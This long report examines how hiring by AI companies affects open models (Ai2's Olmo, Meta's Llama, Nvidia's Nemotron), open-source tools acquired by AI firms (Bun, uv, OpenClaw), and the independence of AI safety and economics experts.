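Olmo Hybrid predates the departures. Ai2 released it on 5 March, a week before Farhadi's exit became public. It combines the transformer's attention mechanism, which looks up details in earlier text, with layers that keep a running summary. It matched the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on a broad knowledge test with 49% less training text. Ai2 found that it also beat Olmo 3 in every main area tested after the second stage of training.

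The later models are much smaller projects. The largest Olmicro model took about a week to train on 128 chips, or roughly 21,500 chip-hours. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took nearly 1.4 million chip-hours, about 64 times as many, although the chips used for Olmicro are newer and faster. None of the releases Ai2 has highlighted since the departures is a general language model as large as Olmo 3.

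Ai2's other work has become more prominent. The monthly headlines in its *Newsletter archive* covered coding agents in February and Olmo Hybrid in March, then web agents, robots, a hospital partnership and climate modelling. None from April to November named a new general language model. Ai2's *Latest research* listed nine posts between 22 October and 25 November, mostly about robotics, satellite data, tools for scientists and tests for AI models. This is a change of emphasis more than of direction, because Ai2 (2025) already counted robotics and Earth observation among that year's main achievements.

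Small models can be a reasonable substitute for large ones in research. According to Ai2, researchers had asked for models they could study on modest hardware. Many had been relying on Pythia, a 2023 suite whose largest model scores around chance on the same knowledge test. The smallest Olmicro model takes about a day to pretrain on a single machine with eight chips, so a university group could repeat the experiment itself. A trend line through the four smaller models' scores predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points, which suggests that experiments on the smaller models can predict results at a somewhat larger size.

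Some abilities appear only in larger models, and researchers need a fully open example to study how they arise. Lambert explains in *Olmo 3*, his Interconnects newsletter post announcing the model, that fully open models have to compete on performance instead of repeating what others did six to twelve months earlier. By that standard, Ai2's position was weaker in late 2026. After leaving, Lambert wrote that fully open post-training methods were about as far behind the leading laboratories as they had ever been, and falling further behind.

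The research agent DR Tulu 2 is evidence that Ai2 can still do strong post-training on a narrower task. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* reports that the agent beat one built on a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model by an average of more than eight points across ten tests. The team trained DR Tulu 2 in simulated search environments, which cut web search fees from $4,548 to $17.52, and published the environments for others to use. Ai2 ran the comparison itself, and an agent's skill at searching is weak evidence of whether the institute could build another strong general model.

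It is too early to know how much the departures delayed the next Olmo. Earlier generations arrived nine to twelve months apart, so by December 2026 the next was only slightly behind that pace. The institute didn't give the new model's size in its October update. If the model is roughly the size of Olmo 3 or larger, the departures will have done little more than delay it. If Ai2 releases only small models from now on, recruitment and funding together will have ended the public's access to new, larger models from a nonprofit.

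Work on Ai2's existing models continues regardless of who works there. Ai2 reported in July that a Danish project was building on one of its designs, which lets organisations train a model together without pooling sensitive data. Lambert describes visiting a leading university where many graduate students told him they were building on Olmo. Beltagy's team also inherited the entire recipe as well as the weights, because Ai2 had published both.

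### Meta's retreat from open models

Meta shows how much can change when open models come from a company. It founded the research group FAIR in 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and for years the group published most of its work. In 2023 FAIR researchers built the first Llama model. Trilogy AI's *The Resurgence of US Open LLMs* describes how the Llama family then became the main American alternative to Chinese open-weight models. Meta released the weights but not the training data.

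Several of FAIR's researchers have since left. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who co-wrote the first Llama paper, left in 2023 to co-found Mistral AI, a Paris company that has released many open-weight models. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at FAIR. LeCun announced a month later that he was leaving to found a company.

Meta's policy changed as well. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company would need to be careful about what it released openly. A year later, Wallstreetcn reported that Meta had launched its first paid language model, at a quarter of Anthropic's price. Charging for access gives Meta good reason not to let people download the model for free.

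Recruitment by rivals doesn't explain most of this. Meta decided where to cut jobs and what to sell, much as Google DeepMind decided to reassign the AlphaFold team. Meta was still hiring from universities at the time, including the Stanford professor Sanmi Koyejo. Mistral, however, is an example of departing researchers spreading open work instead of ending it. Nobody outside Meta can fully continue Llama because its training data was never public. Ai2's successors are better placed to continue Olmo.

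### Who else builds open models

Nvidia has become the most ambitious American developer of open models. Its Nemotron 3 Ultra, released on 4 June 2026, has 550 billion parameters, about 17 times as many as the largest Olmo 3. NVIDIA (2026) describes the Nemotron family as having open weights, training data and recipes, which is close to full openness. Turing Post also describes the company as opening up the whole development process.

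The model is strong but not the best of the open ones. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's researchers report that the model's pretrained version is significantly more accurate than those of several Chinese rivals, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2. Newer Chinese models beat it on a test of command-line coding, according to *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*. It scored 54%, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 67% and Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored 64%. Nvidia's model was about three times as fast as comparable open models.

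Nvidia pays for Nemotron and profits from it indirectly, because people who train and run their own models need chips. Channel Post MEA's *NVIDIA Unveils Nemotron 3 Ultra for AI Agents* reports that H Company, Naver, Nous Research and Prime Intellect have joined an Nvidia coalition that will contribute data, tests and expertise to a joint open model. They will train the model on Nvidia's cloud, so its future will depend heavily on Nvidia. In June 2026 Nvidia also hired the team behind the start-up Essential AI, including Ashish Vaswani, a co-author of the original transformer paper.

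Marin, a fully open project at Stanford, publishes its data and code alongside the weights of its models, the larger of which has 32 billion parameters. Google has provided the computing time through a programme that lends researchers its chips. On Ai2's tests, the pretrained 32-billion model scored 49 in mathematics against Olmo 3's 62, and 31 in coding against 40, but was level on general question answering. One of Koyejo's doctoral students developed that model, and Koyejo then went to Meta. Marin could therefore lose its connection to an experienced adviser just when Ai2 is rebuilding.

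Other fully open models include Apertus, from Switzerland, and K2-V2, from the research group LLM360. K2-V2 has 70 billion parameters and scored 73 in mathematics on Ai2's tests, well above Olmo 3. If Ai2 stopped making fully open models, the public would still have a large one to study, but so few groups can build one that each departure matters more.

The American start-ups are more commercial. Arcee released Trinity Large, an open-weight model for businesses that want to run AI on their own machines. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) explains that such customers often need to know where a model's data came from, what its licence allows and which country's rules apply. Arcee's investors and customers have to cover the cost, so it will keep releasing open models only while free downloads help it sell something else.

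Reflection aims much higher, but in June 2026 it was still training its models and had offered the public only a plan. Its computing deal with SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, would cost about $6 billion if it ran to the end of 2029, though either side can end it with 90 days' notice after the first three months. Nvidia invested $800 million in Reflection, enough to pay for just over five months of that computing.

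Many of the strongest open models come from China, as Axios notes. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai release weights that anyone can use, and they pay for the training themselves. Trilogy AI reports that for much of 2025, most American open releases were overseas models that had been trained further. Even Ai2 relies on Chinese models. Its Molmo 2 model for images and video is based on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, according to OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many models. Ai2 also trained Olmo 3 to prefer good answers partly by pairing the output of a large Qwen model with that of a tiny one.

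| Developer | What the public gets | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Ai2 | Weights, data, code and checkpoints | A private foundation, the NSF and Nvidia |
| Marin | Weights, data and code | Stanford, with computing time from Google |
| Nvidia | Weights, training data and recipes | Nvidia, which sells the chips |
| Arcee | Weights | Investors and business customers |
| Reflection | Still training its models in June 2026 | Investors, including Nvidia |
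| Chinese companies | Mostly weights | The companies and their investors |

Chinese models are a good substitute for researchers who need a capable model to adapt, but a poor one for those studying why a model behaves as it does. They also raise a political worry. A speaker on an Interconnects podcast carried by radio.dk says Amazon's chief executive told investors that customers want a good open model and are anxious about long-term dependence on China. 张 reports that Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college, told The Information that the flow of talent to closed labs weakens the West's ability to compete in open models.

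### Whether open models need a company behind them

Ai2's year can support an optimistic reading. The institute lost its chief executive and a fifth of its core Olmo 3 contributors to one company, but within eight months it had released a new family of fully open models and begun pretraining a successor to Olmo 3. Peter Clark, the interim chief executive, said in Ai2 (2026) that open models "remain fundamental" to its work. Departures also make room for others. Lambert, who writes that he was almost unknown when he joined Ai2 in 2023, attributes much of his rise to senior scientists leaving for closed companies just as public interest in AI surged.

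On a pessimistic reading, open models survive only while companies find them useful. Nvidia supplies half of Ai2's largest grant and the chips in its new cluster. Google provides Marin's computing time. Even a finished model costs money to distribute, and in August 2026 Ai2 (2026) announced that Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open AI work, would roughly triple Ai2's free storage to nearly two petabytes. The only large public contribution in the table is about $75 million over five years from the NSF.

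Both readings are partly right, and which one holds depends mostly on the size of the model. A nonprofit with steady funding can rebuild a team and train models of a few billion parameters, as Ai2 has done. Nobody has shown that a nonprofit can build open models with hundreds of billions of parameters unless a company pays most of the cost. Ai2's board chair doubts that it can, and every developer in the table that has tried is a company.

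Company support may still be more dependable than Meta's history suggests. Meta gave Llama away while it was also trying to build the best models, so it had a reason to keep its models closed once it decided to sell access. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, and open models create customers for them. But Nvidia also sells to the closed laboratories, and it could spend less on Nemotron if open models stopped increasing demand for chips. The public would then keep the released weights and data, but the people who know how to make the next model would be Nvidia employees.

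## What happens to open-source software when its maintainers are hired

Open-source software becomes outdated more slowly than a language model, but it needs more regular maintenance. Maintainers have to fix security holes, answer bug reports and keep the program working as the systems around it change. When a company hires them, the code stays public, but the company decides how much of this work continues.

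A few people can maintain a tool that millions use because each extra copy adds almost no work. Their work grows with the number of bug reports and proposed changes, and most users send neither. One example is uv, which installs Python and the packages that Python programs need. Willison (2026), in *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty*, put its downloads at more than 126 million in a single month. A Python developer counted 536 GitHub accounts that had contributed to uv, but only 57 had made five or more changes. Two of the 57 were bots, one was Anthropic's Claude, and nine belonged to staff of Astral, the company that makes uv. The other 45 belonged to outside contributors.

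uv relies on python-build-standalone, a set of ready-made copies of Python that many other packaging tools also use. Python developers recall in *OpenAI to acquire Astral*, a discussion on the community's forum, that python-build-standalone was a one-person project before Astral took it over.

Open licences don't ensure that software is maintained after its maintainers are hired. The MIT licence, one of the most common, lets anyone copy, change and sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice, but it doesn't oblige anyone to fix bugs. An owner can publish future versions on different terms but can't withdraw the versions already released.

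### From university project to shared infrastructure

Some university projects stopped depending on a few people by moving to a foundation, a nonprofit that looks after a project so that no single company controls it. *From Campus to Community Part Two* (Ruff, 2026) describes the usual path, in which a researcher builds something in the open over several years, publishes it, and then guides it into a foundation, where competing companies can all contribute. Nithya Ruff chairs the board of the Linux Foundation, which hosts many such projects.

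Nithya Ruff argues that AI researchers now leave universities before their projects mature, so their work belongs to their new employer. She points to earlier open-source projects that needed a researcher to stay for years, including Ceph, which spreads stored data across many machines and which Sage Weil developed as a graduate student. Spark, for processing very large datasets, and Ray, for running AI programs on many computers at once, came from Berkeley labs that planned five years ahead. Justin Cappos built five Linux Foundation projects in more than a decade at New York University.

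The argument is plausible, but her evidence is the number of professors who left. Nobody seems to have counted the projects that would otherwise have reached a foundation. In her account, neutral governance came before anyone made money, but the history is less consistent. Weil co-founded a company to sell support for Ceph in 2012, six years before Ceph had its own foundation, and Ray's creators founded Anyscale in 2019, six years before Ray joined one.

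So commercial involvement didn't close the path. But those companies earned their money from the project itself, so they gained when other firms adopted it, and their founders had good reason to keep working on it. A frontier AI company earns its money from other products, and a tool it buys is usually a part of one of them.

### Three deals

Anthropic bought the start-up behind Bun in December 2025. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a browser, and Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, depends on it. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that runs on the user's own computer, but did not buy the project. A month later OpenAI agreed to buy Astral, which makes uv and the Python code checkers Ruff and ty.

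| | Bun | Astral's tools | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | MIT | Permissive open-source licences | MIT |
| Money before the deal | Venture capital, no revenue | Venture capital, plus a package registry for companies, announced in August 2025 | None of its own at first; it began as a weekend project |
| Promise | Same licence, same team, active maintenance, development in public | Support for the open-source tools after the purchase | A foundation, with OpenAI's support |
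| Who directs the work | Anthropic employees | Astral's team, due to join OpenAI's coding group | Steinberger, now an OpenAI employee |

The promises vary in strength. Anthropic promised to keep Bun open source and continue investing in it, and Bun's own announcement added the pledge about the team. OpenAI (2026) promised to continue supporting Astral's open-source projects after the deal closed, but its announcement didn't mention their licences. Astral's founder, Charlie Marsh, went further and promised to keep building in the open. According to *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberger* (Mijares Torres, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenClaw would "live in a foundation". None of the companies said how many people would work on the tools or for how long.

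### Bun under Anthropic

Bun, which Anthropic bought, has the longest record. *What Bun Can Tell Us About AI, Open Source and Anthropic*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, examined the project's commits (recorded changes to its code) and found that Anthropic had kept its promises about the licence, active maintenance and public development. But of about seven identifiable employees from before the purchase, at least four had left or stopped contributing, and a fifth had gone from 745 commits to one.

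The number of people contributing to Bun roughly halved after Anthropic bought it. Commits by Anthropic staff dipped and then recovered, while commits by outsiders fell and stayed low. RedMonk finds this unsurprising, because helping a small start-up is different from helping a rich AI company.

The purchase may not be the main cause, though. Bots already wrote more than half of the commits in August 2025, four months before the purchase, and their share later peaked above 80%. Outsiders had never contributed much code. Commit counts also don't measure how quickly the team answers bug reports, which matters more to most users than who writes the code.

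The biggest change of direction came in May 2026, when the team replaced Bun's Zig code with a version in Rust. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, explained the decision in Bun (2026). JavaScript frees unused memory automatically, but Zig programmers have to write each clean-up by hand, and mixing the two had led to memory leaks and crashes. Rust can run the clean-up automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs.

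The rewrite of Bun from Zig to Rust covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days, according to *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), a report on the Russian site linux.org.ru. Sumner ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. He estimated that the work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices and would have taken three developers about a year. The new version passed every existing test on six platforms and fixed 128 bugs. It also introduced 19 known faults, which the team says it has since fixed. About 4% of the code is in sections marked "unsafe", where Rust relaxes some of its checks.

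Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, complains in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that nobody reviewed the million new lines. He also asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the old code should catch them in the new code. The question is fair, and the 19 faults show that the tests did miss some bugs. But Kelley is not neutral, since he had for years thought Bun's code was poor and was glad to see Bun stop using Zig.

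His account also includes a loss that Bun's own statistics would not show. Bun used to give the Zig Software Foundation $60,000 a year, which the foundation used to pay contributors. The donations stopped after Anthropic bought Bun. Zig thus lost the equivalent of a part-time developer, although Kelley had expected and planned for this.

It is hard to say whether rewriting Bun in Rust served Anthropic or the public. Bun's users get fewer crashes, and Anthropic gets a more reliable base for Claude Code and an advertisement for its models. In July 2026, Claude Code already ran on the Rust version, while the latest stable release for everyone else was still in Zig. That could look like favouritism, but it also exposed Anthropic's own customers to any new faults first.

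### Astral and OpenAI

The public record for Astral's tools is good. Development of uv has continued, and Astral's *Release 0.12.0* (2026), from 28 July, was the first major version since March. But OpenAI's purchase of Astral needed regulatory approval, and the two companies were to stay separate until it closed, so the first months after the announcement are weak evidence of how OpenAI will treat the tools.

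In October 2025 a Python core developer began work on prebuilt copies of Python that would come from python.org, which would end the dependence on python-build-standalone. The plan required Astral to hand over its own modifications. In *OpenAI to acquire Astral*, the developer wrote that he had reviewed them in late January and that the work had been on hold since then because Astral, which supported the idea, was too busy. The delay began before the acquisition deal, so OpenAI didn't cause it, but a public project was already waiting on one company.

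Willison trusts Astral's team but sees two risks. OpenAI could keep the engineers and drop their products, as companies sometimes do after an acquisition. Astral has some of the best Rust engineers in the industry, and OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, is written in Rust. OpenAI could also use its ownership of uv as leverage against Anthropic, since so many of both companies' customers write Python. Willison notes that neither company's announcement mentions the package registry, Astral's one plan for earning money.

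OpenAI has kept buying companies whose software it uses. In November 2026 it announced that it would acquire Pierre, a small company whose open-source libraries already display files and code changes in the Codex app. Anthropic likewise relied on Bun before buying it. A company can buy a tool its product depends on to make sure that somebody maintains it.

### OpenClaw and its foundation

In OpenClaw's case, paid work on the public project increased after its creator was hired. In July 2026, five months after Altman's promise, OpenClaw announced a nonprofit foundation with its first full-time staff, six engineers and four people in operations. The University of Michigan is the largest donor and OpenAI is another major one. Red Hat announced its sponsorship in September (Watt 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation*). Red Hat and the Chinese company Tencent also pay maintainers, so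 several employers now share the work. OpenClaw has continued to publish releases, including *v2026.10.1*.

The foundation doesn't settle who controls OpenClaw. According to its announcement, "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones." Steinberger also leads a team inside OpenAI that works on improvements for both OpenClaw and OpenAI. If OpenClaw's users wanted something that hurt OpenAI, an OpenAI employee would make the decision. The foundation has its own engineers and several donors, so it could overrule or replace him more easily than Bun's users could replace Anthropic, but it hasn't had to try.

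So far, OpenClaw has had enough people willing to help but too little attention from maintainers. Maintainers said in GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* that some contributors used automated systems to submit hundreds of changes at once, while others copied existing submissions to collect badges that made them look trustworthy. The maintainers now use AI tools to review AI-written code and often rewrite promising submissions themselves.

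### Whether users can fork

Defenders of these deals usually say that if an owner neglects a tool, users can fork it, meaning they can copy its code and continue developing it independently. Douglas Creager of Astral, whom Willison quotes, described the worst case for his company's tools as "fork and move on". Armin Ronacher, whose own Python tool merged with uv, wrote in 2024 that uv was easy to fork and maintain.

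Copying the code is the easy part of forking a project. By August 2026 OpenClaw had about 81,000 forks on GitHub, but GitHub calls any personal copy a fork, and very few of these will become separate projects. In the Python discussion, one supporter of forking said he had already forked uv but still had to work out how to build it.

Whoever took over uv would need to be fluent in Rust, care about Python packaging, have free hours every week and not already work for Astral. Participants' estimates of how many people could do the job ranged from perhaps a thousand to fewer than five. Forty-five outsiders have made five or more commits, but probably fewer than that could start at once, since five small changes are little preparation for running a project. Newcomers could learn, as the rescuers in Avelino and colleagues' study did, but those rescuers named lack of time as a main obstacle.

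Whether a fork is practical depends largely on what it has to achieve. One developer who wanted only security fixes was confident he could maintain his own copy. Keeping pace with a well-funded team is harder. A participant in *OpenAI to acquire Astral* saw no reason to fork yet, because Astral was putting in far more paid time than any fork could attract.

Forks have succeeded before, and the discussion mentions several. They had an advantage that a fork of uv or Bun might lack:

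- MariaDB continues the database MySQL. MySQL's own co-creator started it when Oracle was about to take over the original.
- LibreOffice drew much of its team from OpenOffice, which Oracle had also acquired.
- The OpenTofu fork of Terraform, a tool for managing cloud servers, began after Terraform's owner changed the licence. Companies that relied on Terraform pledged paid developers.

In these cases the experienced people had left the owner, or other companies had money at stake. Glimpse, a fork of the image editor GIMP, had neither advantage. It began in 2019 because some users disliked the name GIMP, and it stopped two years later for lack of help. When an AI company hires a tool's maintainers, the people best able to lead a fork work for that company, and they will lead one only if they become unhappy enough to quit. Rival companies are then the most likely source of a fork. Anthropic,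 for instance, could easily afford to maintain a copy of uv if OpenAI misused the original.

uv users may not need a fork if other tools can catch up. In *OpenAI to acquire Astral*, maintainers of pip, the standard Python installer, and similar tools argued that other tools could add most of what makes uv attractive. Much of uv's speed comes from storing each package once and linking to it, which pip could copy. Work was already under way on better handling of conflicting packages and on installing from lock files, which record the exact versions a program needs. But uv is written in Rust, so pip's developers would have to rewrite most of this in Python. They would also need money, because uv got this far with good people paid to work on it full-time.

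AI may make forking easier. If one developer can direct the translation of half a million lines in 11 days, a small group could do more with a fork than the Python developers assumed in March. The group would still need someone who understands the result and can tell a good change from a bad one. They would probably be paying an AI company for the help, possibly the one whose ownership led them to fork.

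### What developers contribute after a job change

Bun's missing team members are too few to support a general rule. Two studies of much larger groups measured programmers' open-source contributions before and after a job change, but neither focused on AI companies.

*What Makes Geeks Tick?* examines how activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions for free, changed after users found a new job. Activity that raises a user's public reputation score fell by 23.7%, while other activity fell by only 7.4%. A busier schedule should reduce both kinds, so the gap of about 16 points suggests that many people had been answering questions partly to impress employers, and did so less once they had a job.

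*Career Concerns As Public Good* (Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck, 2024) used ten GitHub snapshots from 2015 to 2021 to identify about 22,900 developers who had moved to a new place, about a third of whom changed jobs at the same time. Because any move disrupts work, the paper used difference-in-differences to compare people who moved for a job with people who moved for other reasons. In the months before the move, the job movers' public activity was about 12% higher. If developers change jobs every three years, that amounts to 4.9% of all their open-source activity.

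Some of the drop in contributions after a hire is therefore the end of a temporary burst, so counting all of it as a loss would overstate the harm. The work done during the burst was also less useful than usual, since other users starred and copied those projects less often. But Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck found no burst among people who went to big technology companies, so it wouldn't explain any drop in those hires' contributions after they joined.

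The studies also imply that company hiring leads some people to contribute to open source in the hope of getting a job. One manager interviewed for *Rules of Engagement* (2023) said that when he hired engineers for an open-source tool, he first considered people who had already contributed to it.

Both studies mostly cover occasional contributors. A maintainer who reviews everyone else's changes is much harder to replace, and a 20% fall in that person's hours could delay the work of hundreds of others. Nobody seems to have measured how being hired by an AI company affects maintainers' reviewing.

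### When a salary rescues a project

The strongest argument for these deals is that the tools had no secure future without them. Bun had millions of users but, according to its own announcement, was "making $0 in revenue". RedMonk judged that the purchase gave Bun a viable long-term source of support. Bun's downloads have grown from more than 7 million a month at the time of the deal to more than 22 million, though Claude Code probably accounts for some of the growth. Bun's investors would eventually have wanted their money back, so without Anthropic it might have become a paid product or shut down. Kelley disagrees because he thinks Sumner could easily have made a living from crowdfunding, but that income would not have paid a team of seven.

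Companies also pay for much of the work on open-source software that isn't considered at risk. *How Are Paid and Volunteer Open Source Developers Different?* (2024) notes that company employees do most of the work on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. Because many companies employ these developers, no single company can cut off the project's support or control its direction. *Systematic Literature Review of Commercial Participation in Open Source Software* (2024) describes research that linked a wider mix of companies to more volunteers in OpenStack, a cloud computing project. It also reports that paid developers from the same company tend to talk among themselves, which makes it harder for outsiders to follow decisions and learn the work.

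A project whose maintainers work for one company is vulnerable if that company loses interest. Microsoft paid for a team to make Python faster and later closed the team. Mozilla, long the main sponsor of the Rust language, laid off much of its Rust staff in 2020. *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2025) follows 8,870 developers in the Rust community before and after the layoffs. It reports that commits, new developers and new projects all fell below their previous trend, while existing developers left and projects closed at the same rate as before. A count of abandoned projects would therefore miss the decline. Rust recovered when several large companies set up a foundation for it in 2021.

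### Signs that a tool is bending towards its owner

A company that owns an open-source tool can keep every promise about the licence and still run the tool for its own benefit. The most informative test would compare how quickly the maintainers fix problems that affect the owner's product with how quickly they fix problems that affect a competitor's. Bun suits this test unusually well because both Claude Code and its rival OpenCode run on it, and Bun's bug reports are public and dated. If Anthropic's team began to answer OpenCode's users more slowly after December 2025 while answering others as fast as before, that would be good evidence of favouritism. No such comparison seems to exist yet.

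Other signs would be easier to spot, such as an owner adding features that work only with its own AI, publishing the best new parts under a closed licence, or moving planning into private meetings. OpenAI has said it will explore closer links between Astral's tools and Codex. Users will gain if competing coding assistants can use the same links; otherwise, uv will have become part of OpenAI's product. It is harder to judge a maintainer who simply prefers the features their employer needs, since volunteers also work on what they need themselves.

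An owner that wanted to reassure users could give the tool to a foundation. Anthropic did this with MCP, its standard for connecting AI systems to other software, about a year after releasing it. RedMonk points out that companies prefer not to depend on infrastructure that one vendor controls, so giving up some control can win more users. Sharing control usually also brings in code from competitors' engineers, but Anthropic has less need of that for Bun because its models write most of Bun's changes.

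## Whether enough experts remain to examine the companies independently

Anyone with some patience can use Bun's public bug reports to check whether Anthropic favours its own product. Judging whether a new AI model is dangerous, or how many jobs it will eliminate, takes rarer skills and often requires evidence that only the company has. By rough counts, several hundred people who study AI safety full-time still work outside the frontier AI companies. Only about a hundred of them work for organisations that specialise in testing models, and those organisations can see only what the companies allow.

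### Four parts of independence

An expert is fully independent of a company if they can choose what to study, can publish an answer the company dislikes, have access to the evidence, and have no financial stake in the result. Almost nobody meets all four conditions. A tenured professor with no company income can study and publish anything but may see only the public version of a model. A safety researcher inside the company can see far more, but the employer decides which papers come out and often pays partly in shares, which could lose value if the findings are alarming.

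A professor who joins a company therefore gains access and gives up some or all of the rest. Several common arrangements fall between these two positions:

| Arrangement | Choice of question | Freedom to publish | Access to evidence | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor on leave at a company | Within the employer's limits | With the employer's permission | Good | Salary, often shares |
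| Joint appointment | Free in university work | Free in university work, except for company secrets | Good | Part of their income |
| Academic with a company grant | Within the funder's interests | Usually free | Public models only | Hope of renewal |
| Evaluator with free model access | Free | Depends on the agreement | Whatever the company allows | Small |
| Evaluator who hopes for a job at the firm | Free on paper | Free on paper | Whatever the company allows | A possible future salary |

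In July 2026 the Federal Reserve named Chad Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic, to a task force on AI. According to Tiku, Anthropic says he serves as an independent expert. He may well give the Fed frank advice that few outsiders could match, but he isn't independent of Anthropic while it employs him. If he plays down a risk, the other members will find it hard to tell whether he did so because of the evidence or because of his employer. He can choose his own questions again when his leave ends, but a duty of confidentiality usually continues after the job ends.

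Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, chairs the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. O'Brien (2025) suggested in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* that this may be one of the most important roles in the technology industry. The committee governs safety practices across the whole of OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation, so Kolter has more say over the company than any outside critic. But a board member owes the organisation loyalty and discretion, so the public loses him as an independent commentator on OpenAI in exchange for a supervisor inside it. He is also less independent as a commentator on Google and Anthropic, because they are OpenAI's rivals.

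In a joint appointment, the division of time matters as much as the title, because a professor who works one day a week for a company is much closer to an ordinary academic than one who works four. Yann LeCun spent 80% of his time at Facebook while remaining a professor at New York University, according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018). Facebook had at least a dozen AI researchers in dual roles.

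Grants can influence research even if no company reads a draft. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor, said in May 2026 that he would never work for a Big Tech company. He told Tiku that he would still accept AI company money through a third party, since federal funding for science had become uncertain. An intermediary prevents the company from choosing who gets the money, but the researcher still knows where it came from.

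The OpenAI Foundation is a harder case, because its wealth consists mainly of OpenAI shares. It has advertised for someone to fund AI safety research who can find the right people and "convince them to start new work" (*Program Officer, AI Model Safety*). This funding may support valuable research that nobody else would fund, but it also gives an organization with a stake in OpenAI some influence over which questions outsiders study.

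METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, has a stricter funding policy. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the frontier ones, but it discloses that it uses large numbers of free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. Free tokens are a smaller temptation than a salary because evaluators can use them only to run models. However, a company that disliked a report could disrupt METR's work by no longer providing them.

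The hope of a job is the conflict of interest that disclosure rules are least likely to catch. Casper said that most people on his former floor at MIT had some idea of a future in which they work for Anthropic. He thinks this narrows what researchers study and what policies they recommend. The hope of a job may do less harm to technical testing than to policy work, because finding a serious flaw in a company's model is a good way to impress the company, while recommending a law that would cut its revenue probably isn't.

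### Economists, a mathematician and two who declined

AI companies have also hired from philosophy and public policy departments, Tiku reports, but the best-documented moves are those of the three economists: Jones and Anton Korinek, who joined Anthropic, and Alex Imas, who joined Google. All three had already published research on the economic benefits that very advanced AI might bring, so optimistic papers from them now wouldn't by themselves show that their employers had changed their views.

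Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation that studies AI's impact on workers, expects the three to push for the release of more company data. But she warned that it would be a loss if they couldn't speak freely, because few experts both know the technology well and have the public's trust. On the day the Pew Research Center reported that 49% of Americans were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, Google published a report which found that AI was helping workers rather than replacing them, and major news outlets repeated the finding in their headlines. It may be right, but it is more convincing if economists with no tie to Google can test it.

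In economics, outsiders may not need much of what the companies have. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time and left in May 2026, had pushed the company to share data on how people use ChatGPT. She told Tiku that such data can't show whether an employer is about to replace a worker with an AI agent, but watching a company redesign its work can. University economists can do that without an AI company's permission. When economists join AI companies, the public loses their time and their freedom to speak, and the access they gain may be worth less than it appears.

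Jacob Tsimerman's move to OpenAI's safety division takes away little independent judgement about AI, because he was a mathematician rather than a critic of the company. He won the Fields Medal for helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture, and he considers AI safety the most important issue of our time, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. BetaKit reports that he is leaving the University of Toronto, while Tiku lists him among those on leave. The public loses his teaching and mathematics, and the safety division gains a very able person.

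In September 2026, Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas explained in the legal publication Lawfare why they chose to stay outside the AI companies. They write that AI agents at OpenAI perform the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour, and that the company's researchers use models months ahead of anything the public has. People who can use AI in this way, they argue, will become more productive and more powerful. Chandar and Frazier call the place where this expertise is gathering the "Silicon Tower", and they have watched colleagues from both their universities leave for it. They fear that the gap between insiders and outsiders will weaken society's ability to govern AI.

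If knowledge inside the companies is months ahead of public knowledge, experts who refuse to join will stay independent but fall behind. This affects people who study the newest models most, and lawyers or economists less, because knowledge of courts or labour markets doesn't go out of date when a company trains a new model.

Refusing a job protects the public's supply of experts only if the company doesn't hire someone from another university instead. Experts who stay independent may also have a smaller audience. Casper said that a friend who works on Capitol Hill had told him lawmakers prefer to talk to experts with some industry affiliation. If that preference is common, legislatures may not consult independent experts who know enough to advise them.

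### Counting safety researchers

AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting against their developers' intentions. No sound count exists of how many people do this work inside and outside the companies. The most detailed attempt is by McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, who listed organisations and estimated their full-time equivalents, so that two half-time researchers count as one. Grouping his entries for technical research gives this division:

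| Where they worked, September 2025 | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta | 90 |
| METR and Apollo Research, which test models | 50 |
| The British government's AI Security Institute | 50 |
| University groups | About 130 |
| Other nonprofits, start-ups and training programmes | About 280 |

On these figures, the frontier AI companies employed about 15% of the field, so most safety researchers still worked elsewhere. The field had also grown, from about 300 people in McAleese's 2022 estimate to about 600, though part of that increase came from organisations he had missed in 2022.

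The company figures are weak, however. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, but *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* describes each final number as an intuitive guess. Several readers thought the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were too small.

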